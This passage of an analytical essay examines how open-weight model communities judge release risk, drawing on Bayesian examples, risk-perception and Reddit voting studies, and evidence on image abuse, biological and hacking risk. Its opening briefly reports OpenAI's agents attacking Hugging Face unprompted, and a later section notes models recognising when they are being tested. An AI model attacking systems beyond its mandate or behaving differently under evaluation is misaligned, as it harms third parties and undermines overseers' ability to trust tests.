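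Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, treated the hack as a sign that the company's non-profit board might not be supervising it properly. People who worry about loss of control could also point out that the agents attacked a real company without any criminal asking them to, which makes that risk harder to dismiss as remote. The attack also shows that keeping weights private does not by itself contain a system, but if the same model had been public, OpenAI could have stopped only its own copies.

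The episode supports two claims made for open models, that they help defenders and that relying on a few companies is dangerous. It weakens a third, that loss of control is a remote risk. It does not measure how much harm criminals do with released weights. Someone who already favours open models can easily remember the first two points and forget the third.

### Amodei's statement and the replies

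Amodei published his post on open weights days after the companies' letter. He opposed a ban but disputed the signatories' claim that openness helps people build safeguards. CBS News reported that he thought openness was at least as likely to hinder that work. Both positions have some support, since anyone can study an open model's weaknesses without asking permission, including people who want to exploit them.

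Amodei's company repeated the concern more bluntly in October 2026, when Guillaume Princen, its head of international business, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, replied, according to Cybernews, that all advanced models have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see. His answer works well for flaws in the software around a model, and for a business deciding which product to install. It doesn't address Princen's main worry, which was that a developer can no longer correct or withdraw a model once somebody has downloaded it.

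OpenAI, the other large closed lab, took a different public position from Anthropic. It signed the letter, and it says that America needs both open and closed models and that federal rules should not entrench incumbents. By then OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had published open-weight models. Each company's position fits its product range, so a sceptic should discount both. Their disagreement still shows that the closed labs do not share a single position on open weights.

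### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Suppose a listener thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and a closed lab that warns about 90% of those would give 90 correct warnings. Suppose the lab also warns about 60% of the 900 harmless models, because it gains when people believe it. That adds 540 false alarms. Only 90 of the lab's 630 warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

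A disinterested source might also warn about 90 of the dangerous models but raise false alarms about only 10% of the harmless ones, which is another 90. Half of its warnings would be correct, so a warning from it should raise the listener's belief that a model is dangerous to 50%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show how two people who hear the same warning from different sources can reasonably reach very different conclusions. Even the heavily discounted warning in the example increases belief slightly, so a listener can conclude little from the source's interest alone. It is a mistake to take a lab's warning as evidence that open weights are safer than previously thought, unless the lab is more likely to warn about a harmless model than a dangerous one.

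The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. GPT-2 was arguably a false alarm, but the company stated its doubts, and one case can't establish that labs raise false alarms 60% of the time. The rate also differs between kinds of warning. A company has little to gain by inventing a story in which its own agents hack another firm, so there is hardly any reason to doubt OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. Anthropic's honesty matters much less when it reports a bug that other programmers can inspect than when it makes a general prediction about misuse.

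The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Suppose a company with open-weight models to promote would call 95% of harmless models safe, and also 80% of dangerous ones. Of the 1,000 models, it would call 855 harmless ones and 80 dangerous ones safe. Its assurance should lower a listener's belief that a model is dangerous from 10% to just under 9%, so it is about as uninformative as the lab's warning.

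### When discounting becomes bias

Discounting claims because of their source becomes a bias when people do it to only one side. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA were well aware of the commercial reasons for publishing models, such as giving one product away to sell another. Members noted that Meta had gained an early advantage from releasing Llama. But they did not see such motives as malicious, and were content as long as the arrangement benefited both parties.

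People can accept a free model from a self-interested company without believing what it says, so doing this while distrusting closed labs is not necessarily a double standard. They can run the model to see whether it works, but they usually can't check a claim that releasing it will do no harm to strangers. The members would be biased if they dismissed a closed lab's warning because of its motives but accepted Meta's assurances of safety at face value. Lee and colleagues do not report anyone doing this, or anyone challenging such an assurance.

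Members check open products that affect them. They accused people who posted impressive test scores of cherry-picking, and reported models that did badly on the members' own tasks. In March 2026, one of the discussions in AI Signal revealed that the web interface of OpenCode, a coding tool its makers promoted as local, passed every request through the developer's server. These examples show scepticism about quality and privacy, but they don't show whether members are equally sceptical about claims that a release is harmless.

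Members may also have something to sell. Lee and colleagues found that many offered customised models or installed systems on businesses' own premises. These people stand to lose if regulators restrict open weights, and although their losses would be smaller than Meta's, they would feel them much more personally. To be consistent, a member who discounts Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic sells Claude should also discount a fellow member's confidence that releases are safe if that member earns a living from them.

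Another form of bias is to treat warnings from public institutes and academics as if they came from the labs. In the worked example, the lab's warning brought the listener's belief to 14%. Suppose a public institute, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, then tests the model itself and also gives a warning. If the institute's false-alarm rate is 10%, its warning should raise the belief to 60%. A listener who assigns the institute the lab's 60% false-alarm rate will reach only 20%. If the institute had only passed on the lab's results, though, its warning would have added no information, and the listener would be right to stay at 14%.

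Independence therefore needs to be checked in each case. An institute may depend on labs for access to models or hire their former staff, and some academics receive money from companies on one side or the other. These ties justify some skepticism, but less than a company selling a competing product deserves.

The forum members who called "safety" a front for regulatory capture might distrust everyone who uses the word, but neither source gives direct evidence that these communities treat independent warnings like the labs' own. Lee and colleagues record no reaction to a warning from an institute or a university, and the threads about Anthropic that AI Signal summarises concern a company with an obvious stake. An experiment could test this by showing members the same result about a model under the name of a lab, an institute or an open-weight company, and comparing how much they believed it.

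People who think the risk is high can be biased in the same ways. A safety researcher who dismisses Hugging Face's account of the attack as advertising for open models but treats Anthropic's warnings as neutral expertise is discounting only one side's claims. So is anyone who assumes that hobbyists defend open weights just because they enjoy them.

The Czech site Volný deals fairly with a source that has a stake in the issue. Its article on Princen's remark notes that Anthropic competes with companies that publish weights, may gain if customers come to regard open models as risky, and is reportedly preparing to go public. It then says that none of this makes him wrong, and looks for someone with a different interest who has made the same point. OpenAI had done so in the documentation for its own open-weight models, where it acknowledged that a developer cannot withdraw access from people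 who have downloaded them. The July letter's signatories, who want fewer restrictions, also accept that developers lose control. This admission goes against their own interest, so there is almost no reason to discount it. But the two sides do not agree on how much harm follows.

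## Personal experience, membership and voting

Hobbyists who distrust the labs can still judge a model by running it on their own computers, and most of what they see looks harmless. A small model compressed to fit a gaming graphics card stops following instructions, makes up facts and writes code that doesn't run. After a year of correcting these mistakes, a user may find it hard to believe that releasing a model like this could help somebody build a weapon.

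### Why a familiar model seems safe

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate how risky or beneficial 30 activities and technologies were, including bicycles, surgery and nuclear power. Participants then described each risk on nine scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can avoid harm through skill or care, whether the risk is old or new, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

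Ratings on several of the nine scales tended to rise and fall together, so the psychologists could summarise all nine with two factors. One, which they called dread, combined catastrophe, certain death and a gut feeling of fear. The other, unknown risk, was high for dangers that are new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood. By 1987, when Slovic published *Perception of risk*, dread also included a lack of control and an uneven split of risks and benefits.

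Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online and got almost the same ranking of risks. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others against it. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people each year. Whether a risk was involuntary or uncontrollable contributed more to dread than it had in 1978. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, from Nieman Reports, gives the example that we fear the driver in the next car who is on the phone more than we fear using our own phone at the wheel.

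The surveys compare technologies that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show how much free choice alone lowers someone's estimate of risk. In the 1978 study, the two dimensions helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. This measure is closer to the belief that release risk is too small to justify restrictions than to a belief about the number of victims.

A local model seems low-risk on nearly every scale of perceived risk. Its owner chose to install it, knows how it usually behaves, sees its mistakes at once and can switch it off. The misuse that worries safety researchers is new, hard to observe and possibly catastrophic, and it affects people who never chose the risk. The owner may be right to feel in control, but switching off one copy does not protect someone who receives a scam message written with another.

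Liking a technology also seems to make it look safer. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, 2000) gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks as lower, despite reading nothing new about the risks. Time pressure strengthened the link between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk. The paper's explanation is that people base both judgments on their overall feeling about the technology.

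If the same thing happens with AI, a hobbyist who enjoys tinkering would underestimate the harm from released models without having thought about it, and someone who hates AI-generated art or lost a contract to a chatbot would overestimate it in the same way. None of the studies described so far tested this on people who run local models.

### What a year with a small model can show

People who use models daily also learn things that frightened outsiders don't know, such as how often a fluent answer is wrong. Suppose a user has given a model 200 difficult chemistry problems and it has failed every one. If the model could solve 1.5% of such problems, it would fail all 200 only about 5% of the time, so its true success rate is probably below 1.5%. This is good evidence of how the model performs on those problems when that user prompts it, but a trained chemist or someone who fine-tuned the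 model might get better results.

The same experience is much weaker evidence about rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 were a criminal whom the model helped a great deal, a million users would include ten such criminals, but a hobbyist who knows 200 other users would have about a 99.8% chance of knowing none of them. Everyone in the hobbyist's circle could honestly report never having seen any harm.

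Experience with a weak model is an especially poor guide to stronger ones, because small gains in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 1 attempt in 200, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 6 in 10. Someone who had used the weaker model for months could reasonably conclude that it can't do the task, but would be wrong to assume the same of the stronger one. In real tasks some mistakes can be repaired, so the improvement is less abrupt, but greater reliability still helps.

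People who test models for dangerous behaviour have the opposite experience from hobbyists. They spend days trying to make a model do something terrible, and the results their colleagues share are the most alarming ones. This makes them better placed than hobbyists to know the worst a model can do, but not how often anyone uses it that way, which hobbyists are better placed to know.

### Who joins

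Who joins a forum can make its members less likely than the wider population to judge release risk to be high, even if nobody leaves or changes their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people judge the risk to be high, and 2% of those 300 join a forum about local models, compared with 10% of the other 700. The forum then has 6 members who judge the risk to be high and 70 who don't, so about 8% of its members judge it to be high, compared with 30% of the original 1,000 people.

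Persuasion could produce the same mix of opinions. If 76 people joined regardless of their opinions, about 23 of them would judge the risk high. If 17 of those later changed their minds, 6 would still judge it high. A researcher who counted opinions on a single day would find 6 out of 76 in both cases.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly opinions about risk influence the decision to join, and the five-to-one ratio in the example is invented. Lee and colleagues found that members came to r/LocalLLaMA for privacy, low costs and experimentation, which appeal to worried people too. If 6% of the worried group joined instead of 2%, about 20% of members would judge the risk high. Selection would still lower the share, but by much less. Selection can skew a safety institute just as much. If the example's two joining rates were swapped, 30 of the institute's 44 recruits, or 68%, would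 judge the risk high.

Selection of this kind did happen in another part of Reddit, its political forums. In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) analysed 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018. They placed about 10,000 forums on a left-right scale according to which other forums the same people commented in, and tracked individual users' movements between them. Political activity moved sharply towards the extremes in 2016, when users new to political forums accounted for 38% of it. The shift was 2.17 times as large as it would have been if those newcomers had matched the previous year's average, so their arrival explains slightly more than half of it.

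Few users moved far towards an extreme. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% shifted by at least one standard deviation over 12 months, and this share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. The groups that moved did so in the same months, regardless of how long they had been active, which suggests that they were reacting to the election and not to time spent on Reddit.

These results make selection a serious explanation for agreement on r/LocalLLaMA, but they are about American politics and measure where people commented, not what they believed. The data would not show the change in a member who stayed in one forum for three years and gradually stopped worrying about misuse.

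### What early votes do

Reddit's members vote posts and comments up or down, and the site uses the scores to decide what people see first. A comment may score highly because it is good, or because early voters liked it and others followed them. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a single up-vote or down-vote when they were posted.

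The next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than an untreated comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who apparently wanted to correct them, and the two roughly cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team checked whether the fake votes had only attracted people who were more inclined to up-vote. They found little sign of this, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people judging the comment differently.

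Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, with a less reassuring result for unpopular opinions. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program cast random votes on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and checked the scores four days later. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average. An up-vote on a comment made no significant difference in the main comparison, although some other tests found one. A down-vote lowered a comment's final score by 37%.

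The difference between the sites may come from how they sort comments. The news site listed them by time, whereas on Reddit a down-voted comment drops below its neighbours, so fewer people see it and can defend it. On r/LocalLLaMA this would mostly affect the order of the comments, because Reddit showed the top 200 by default and even the busy threads that Lee and colleagues sampled averaged 119. Readers who stop after the first ten would still miss the comments ranked lower.

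Suppose a member asks under a popular release whether anyone has considered how scammers might use it, and the first reader finds the question tiresome and votes it down. On average, the comment would end up with a noticeably lower score than it would have without that vote. Later readers could then take the low score as the forum's opinion. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on their votes, so readers may not think to correct for it.

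The vote experiments measure clicks rather than beliefs, and neither team looked at comments about AI risk. The experiments still suggest caution in using scores as evidence, including the scores of threads complaining about Anthropic. Many of the votes in a 4,000-point thread depended on earlier votes, so the score reflects far fewer than 4,000 independent judgments.

### Discussion among people who agree

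Talking with like-minded people can make opinions more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups were from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others were from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

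A common explanation for the shift is that a group of people who lean the same way thinks of many arguments for their side and few against it. Each member already knew some of the favourable arguments and now hears others. Members may also want to look at least as committed as everyone else. Some of the new arguments may be good, so the shift isn't necessarily a mistake, but members have heard a one-sided selection of arguments.

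Conditions are similar in a thread about banning open models if nearly everyone who replies opposes a ban. But the experiment put 63 people in deliberately like-minded groups that met face to face. Forum members can leave a discussion at any time and read opposing views in another tab. Any such effect is also more likely among the few members who write most.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied how people protect opinions that mark them as members of a group, which he calls identity-protective cognition. He and his colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. Some saw a table about a skin cream, and others saw one about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table. On the gun control table, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between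 left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan thought that skilled people use their skill to find the flaw in a result they dislike and check less carefully when they like the answer.

If this applied to open models, technical expertise would not protect a forum from bias and might make it worse. A skilled member would readily find weaknesses in a study of misuse but accept a reassuring benchmark with less scrutiny. A skilled safety researcher would likewise be quick to find weaknesses in a reassuring study.

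Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding about numerical skill. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. The simpler idea that people go easier on evidence that suits their side doesn't depend on that finding, but this behavior has another possible explanation. Someone with good reasons to believe that gun bans fail should be suspicious of a table that suggests otherwise. It is hard to tell from experiments like Kahan's whether people are being loyal to a group or reasonably relying on what they already believe.

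### Evidence that Reddit users hear the other side

Political discussion on Reddit is less closed than discussion in the Colorado groups. In *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021) identified supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by the campaign forums they posted in, then examined 716,765 replies among them on r/politics during 2016. Each side replied to the other slightly more often than chance would predict. Clinton supporters addressed 72% of their replies to Trump supporters, compared with about 66% expected by chance, and Trump supporters addressed 38% of theirs to Clinton supporters, compared with 34% expected.

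Trump supporters also kept commenting in large numbers even though Clinton supporters got better scores on r/politics. This suggests that low scores don't necessarily drive a minority out. *Evidence of Demographic rather than Ideological Segregation in News Discussion on Reddit* (Monti, 2023) reports a similar preference for engaging with the other side over five years of r/news, though people there did separate by age and income.

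The researchers chose r/politics because both sides went there. The campaign forums were more one-sided, and r/The_Donald declared itself open to "Trump Supporters Only" and removed dissenters. r/LocalLLaMA is not a campaign forum, and its members argue constantly about licences, companies and test results. But it has no obvious equivalent of the opposing camp, because someone who thinks weights should stay private has little reason to visit a forum about running them. The findings about r/politics therefore apply only partly to r/LocalLLaMA. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022), which reviews earlier research, also reports that users favour forums that match their ideology, but that echo chambers are weaker on Reddit than on Facebook or Twitter.

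Hearing opposing views may not soften people's opinions. On r/politics, replies between the two camps were more negative in tone than replies within them. Bright, Marchal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)* that like-minded groups often discuss opposing views in order to undermine them. The r/LocalLLaMA threads about Anthropic's accusations of distillation fit that description fairly well, since members discussed the company's claims at length and mostly attacked its motives. *Integrated or Segregated?* (2024) notes that experiments have often tested whether contact between parties reduces hostility, but that evidence from real discussions on social media is limited.

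### Claims that members can test

r/LocalLLaMA is good at finding out whether technical claims are true. When a member published a model called WizardVicunaLM and could not afford to train larger versions, others donated computing power, trained them and shared the results. When someone measured how much accuracy models lose through quantisation, other members added their own tests of 8-bit, 6-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit versions. Developers who received criticism of their benchmark scores usually ran new evaluations or released better models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2023 that he pretty much trusted only two evaluations of language models, and one was the forum's comments section.

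Relying on personal experience works because members can easily check each other's claims. A member who doubts that a compressed model still writes good code can download it and find out the same evening. Others can repeat the test, and whoever made a false claim loses some standing. Early up-votes may help a bad model for a day, but they don't change how well it runs when members try it.

Members can't check from personal experience whether a release will do little harm. They would have to know, for example, who used the model for fraud, how much the fraudsters earned, and what they would have earned with other tools. The harm may come months later, and members can't see what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private. Members who are wrong will probably never find out, so their reputations don't suffer, and those who warn correctly get no credit. Votes and agreement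 have more influence when members have no results to check them against.

The topics in the vote experiment offer some support for this contrast. MIT News reported that early up-votes had a snowball effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about IT, economics, general news or fun. Release risk is partly about computers and partly about politics, and by this reasoning the political part would be more vulnerable to early votes. The topics fit the contrast only loosely, though, because claims about economics are hardly easier to check than claims about business. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the subjectivity of a topic explains the difference, but the experiment couldn't settle the question.

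Some claims about release risk can be tested, and members of open-source AI communities know a lot about them. They can measure how long it takes to strip a model of its refusals, how much ability it loses in the process, and what hardware it then needs. Their experience on these questions deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. They could also test harmless parts of misuse, such as whether a local model writes a more convincing sales email than an amateur does. They can't responsibly test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and most couldn't judge its answers if they tried.

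Warnings have the same weakness. A safety researcher who predicts that open weights will lead to a catastrophe within ten years cannot be proved wrong by year three. Laboratory tests of what a model knows and can do provide some evidence, but safety researchers too must judge whether those abilities will lead to actual harm, and their colleagues are likely to share their judgment.

### Separating selection from persuasion

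None of the studies of the forum described so far, including Lee and colleagues', tracked individual members' views on release risk over time. It is therefore unknown whether members arrived with the low-risk judgment, acquired it there, or kept it while those who disagreed left.

Researchers could start with old comments and group members by the year they joined, as Waller and Anderson did, but they would need to analyse what people wrote as well as where they wrote it. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians* (2023) does this for political hostility and finds that each new group of users was generally more hostile than the ones before it. The archive is probably too thin to do the same for release risk, since members seldom discussed the subject and few wrote often enough to have discussed it twice.

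A better survey would ask people about release risk when they first join the forum and every six months after that, with separate questions for misuse, loss of control and the other claims. It would keep surveying people who leave, and include a comparison group with similar jobs and hardware who never joined. If newcomers differed from the comparison group on their first day, selection would explain that difference. If the people who left were more worried than those who stayed, selection would also have affected who remained. A change in views among those who stayed, but not in the comparison group, would indicate persuasion.

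The comparison group is essential because outside events can change everyone's mind at once, as the election apparently did in 2016. If both groups became more worried after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the forum would not be the cause.

Even if the members who stayed had clearly changed their views, either good arguments or social pressure could have caused the change, and only pressure counts as reinforcement. An experiment with votes could help distinguish the two. Reddit lets moderators hide the scores of new comments for a time, so they could do this in randomly chosen threads and ask readers of threads with and without visible scores the same questions about risk. Both groups would see similar arguments, so if those who could see the scores ended up closer to the majority's opinion, the votes would have influenced them.

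## How far the evidence supports the low-risk judgment

Social pressure can strengthen a true belief as easily as a false one, so judging whether release risk is small requires evidence about harm. That evidence differs greatly by type of harm. People have used open image models to harm many others. Nobody has shown that open language models help novices make biological weapons. The evidence on hacking became much less reassuring during 2026.

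### The marginal-risk framework

A member of r/LocalLLaMA who asks whether scammers need a language model is asking about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing it. Its 25 authors include academics as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, so some have a stake in openness, but the steps do not favour either side.

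1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the people who might misuse a model, their resources and their method, for example a small gang that sends fraudulent emails tailored to each victim.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. The gang could already write such emails by hand.
3. Describe existing defences. Spam filters may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a program wrote it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Here it would have to show that the gang cheats more people than it could with a closed model or no model at all.
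5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition. Better filters, perhaps built with open models, might cancel part of it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They stress that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk. The paper doesn't support the conclusion that open models add little risk, though it is easy to mistake a lack of proof of added risk for evidence that the added risk is small.

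The judgment also depends on whether an open release is compared with the world as it is or with a closed release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming in the second comparison that a closed release is safe, since people also get around the safeguards on closed models.

They also acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to publish, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems take control from people.

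The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of about 30 governments, also frames the question as whether publishing weights raises or lowers a given risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models. The 2026 edition puts more emphasis on what sets open weights apart, such as developers' inability to recall them.

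### Twelve releases that each pass the test

Judging releases one at a time can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose the chance of a serious attack each year is 1% without open models, and a developer may publish any model that adds less than 0.5 percentage points. One company publishes a model that adds 0.3 points, raising the chance to 1.3%. The next company compares its model with a world that already contains the first one, finds that it also adds 0.3 points, and publishes. After twelve such releases the chance is 1 + 12 × 0.3 = 4.6%, more than four times the original figure, even though every release passed the test. If every company had measured the total increase from the original 1%, the second release would have failed because it would have brought that increase to 0.6 points.

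*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that comparing an open model with closed ones on the day of release can't settle how much harm will follow, because people can retrain the model afterwards. It adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the comparison less reliable. The framework would reserve the strictest checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models. But closed models keep improving, so a developer that always stayed slightly behind them could release a far more dangerous model every year without facing those checks.

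The usual reply is that the extra risk would have arrived anyway. The strength of this reply depends on how well closed labs' safeguards work. If closed models alone had raised the chance of an attack to 4.6%, the twelve open releases would have added nothing. But if filters and account checks had limited the rise from closed models to 2%, the open releases together would account for the other 2.6 points.

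If another open-weight developer would supply the same capability, withholding a model only delays its availability. Suppose a model would add 0.3 percentage points of risk a year, and a rival would publish an equivalent three months later. A company that holds the model back then prevents 0.3 × 3/12 = 0.075 points of risk, or less than one chance in a thousand. Each of the twelve companies could make this calculation correctly and publish, even though the chance would have stayed at 1% if all of them had held back. The reply is therefore better as a defence of one company's decision to publish than as an argument against a rule that binds them all.

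Events in 2026 show how quickly a substitute for a restricted model can appear. In June, Lambert's *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) described an export restriction that amounted to a ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, began offering its GLM-5.2 model while people were still absorbing the news. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), security leaders who defended Fable 5 wrote that people could replicate the ability at issue with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models or Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7.

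CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the US government, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, and Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's at the end of July. Keeping GLM-5.2 private would probably have delayed this level of hacking ability in open models by only about six weeks. This supports the view that a single release changes little.

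### Sexual images

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. People were making sexual fakes with Photoshop and face-swapping programs before open image models existed, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open models pose considerable marginal risk here. Someone can retrain an open image model on pictures of one person, and once that version is available, people with no technical skill can use it to make as many fakes as they like. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, whereas a closed image service could block some of these requests.

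The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, has documented the worst cases. In 2023 it counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 criminal under UK law. The foundation reported that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. It found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

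These counts depend on where analysts look, and they don't separate open tools from closed ones. But Casper and colleagues draw partly on the foundation's work when they state that modified open image models are the most common tools for making this material. Nobody knows how many offenders would have found another way to make such images. Still, having the weights lets offenders work offline, retrain a model on a chosen victim and run it without any filter, so it is hard to argue that open models added little.

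Restricting new models can't undo most of this harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people will keep misusing the image models they already have, even if future ones have robust safeguards. Another image model of the same quality would therefore add little harm, while a much better video model could add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible and justified to crack down on models tailored for abuse and on the images themselves. Most of the hobbyists Kang and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar from platforms.

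None of this shows that open language models do comparable damage.

### Biological weapons

Experiments with people have mostly been reassuring about biological risk. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found that language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

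In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses, since a determined user would remove the refusals. The strengthened model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

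OpenAI was judging its own product, but the study used a method that others could criticise, and it reported a small increase when it could have claimed none. Its comparison with other open models has the problem illustrated by the twelve-release example. A slight increase over the best existing open model is acceptable once, but it does not show how much more capable open models have become since 2023. Comparing the model with a fixed danger level avoids this problem, provided that the company does not change the level.

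In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with language models or with the internet alone. The study took place in the summer of 2025, and its tasks together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. About four people (5.2%) in the language model group completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The language model group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

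When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that using a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial rules out a huge advantage for novices using models from mid-2025, but its results are compatible with the models lowering the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. It also didn't test later models or trained biologists, who could get further with the same help.

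Those later models contain more technical knowledge. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Open models were close behind by 2025, as gpt-oss-120b's scores on practical know-how showed. The reassurance therefore now comes from the difficulty of turning good advice into successful laboratory work, which Hong's participants experienced, and from the small number of people who want to try, rather than from gaps in models' knowledge.

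Some people do try to misuse AI models. CBS News reported that Anthropic had revealed uses of Claude that "could support biological weapons development", and that the company banned and reported the accounts. Closed models therefore attract dangerous users too, though Anthropic could remove them. For models that people run privately, the absence of a known attack is better evidence that no one has carried out an attack than that no one has attempted one, because a completed attack would be hard to hide.

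### Hacking

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded using an open model. One of their stated assumptions, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, was in doubt by 2026.

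AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from the level of a technical novice to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a separate test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

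AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests and its simulated networks have no active defenders. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Their safeguards hardly interfered. An attempt on the network cost an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either of the Claude models.

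Kimi K3, released shortly afterwards, seemed to show that open models were still far behind the leading ones. AISI and CAISI tested it together on ExploitBench. According to The Decoder, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code, on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used the result to suggest that "the alarm may exceed the threat". That alarm came partly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had warned in August that open models with near-leading hacking skills would help attackers considerably.

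But Brockman's warning was about GLM-5.3, a newer model than Kimi K3 that Z.ai had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported at launch that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

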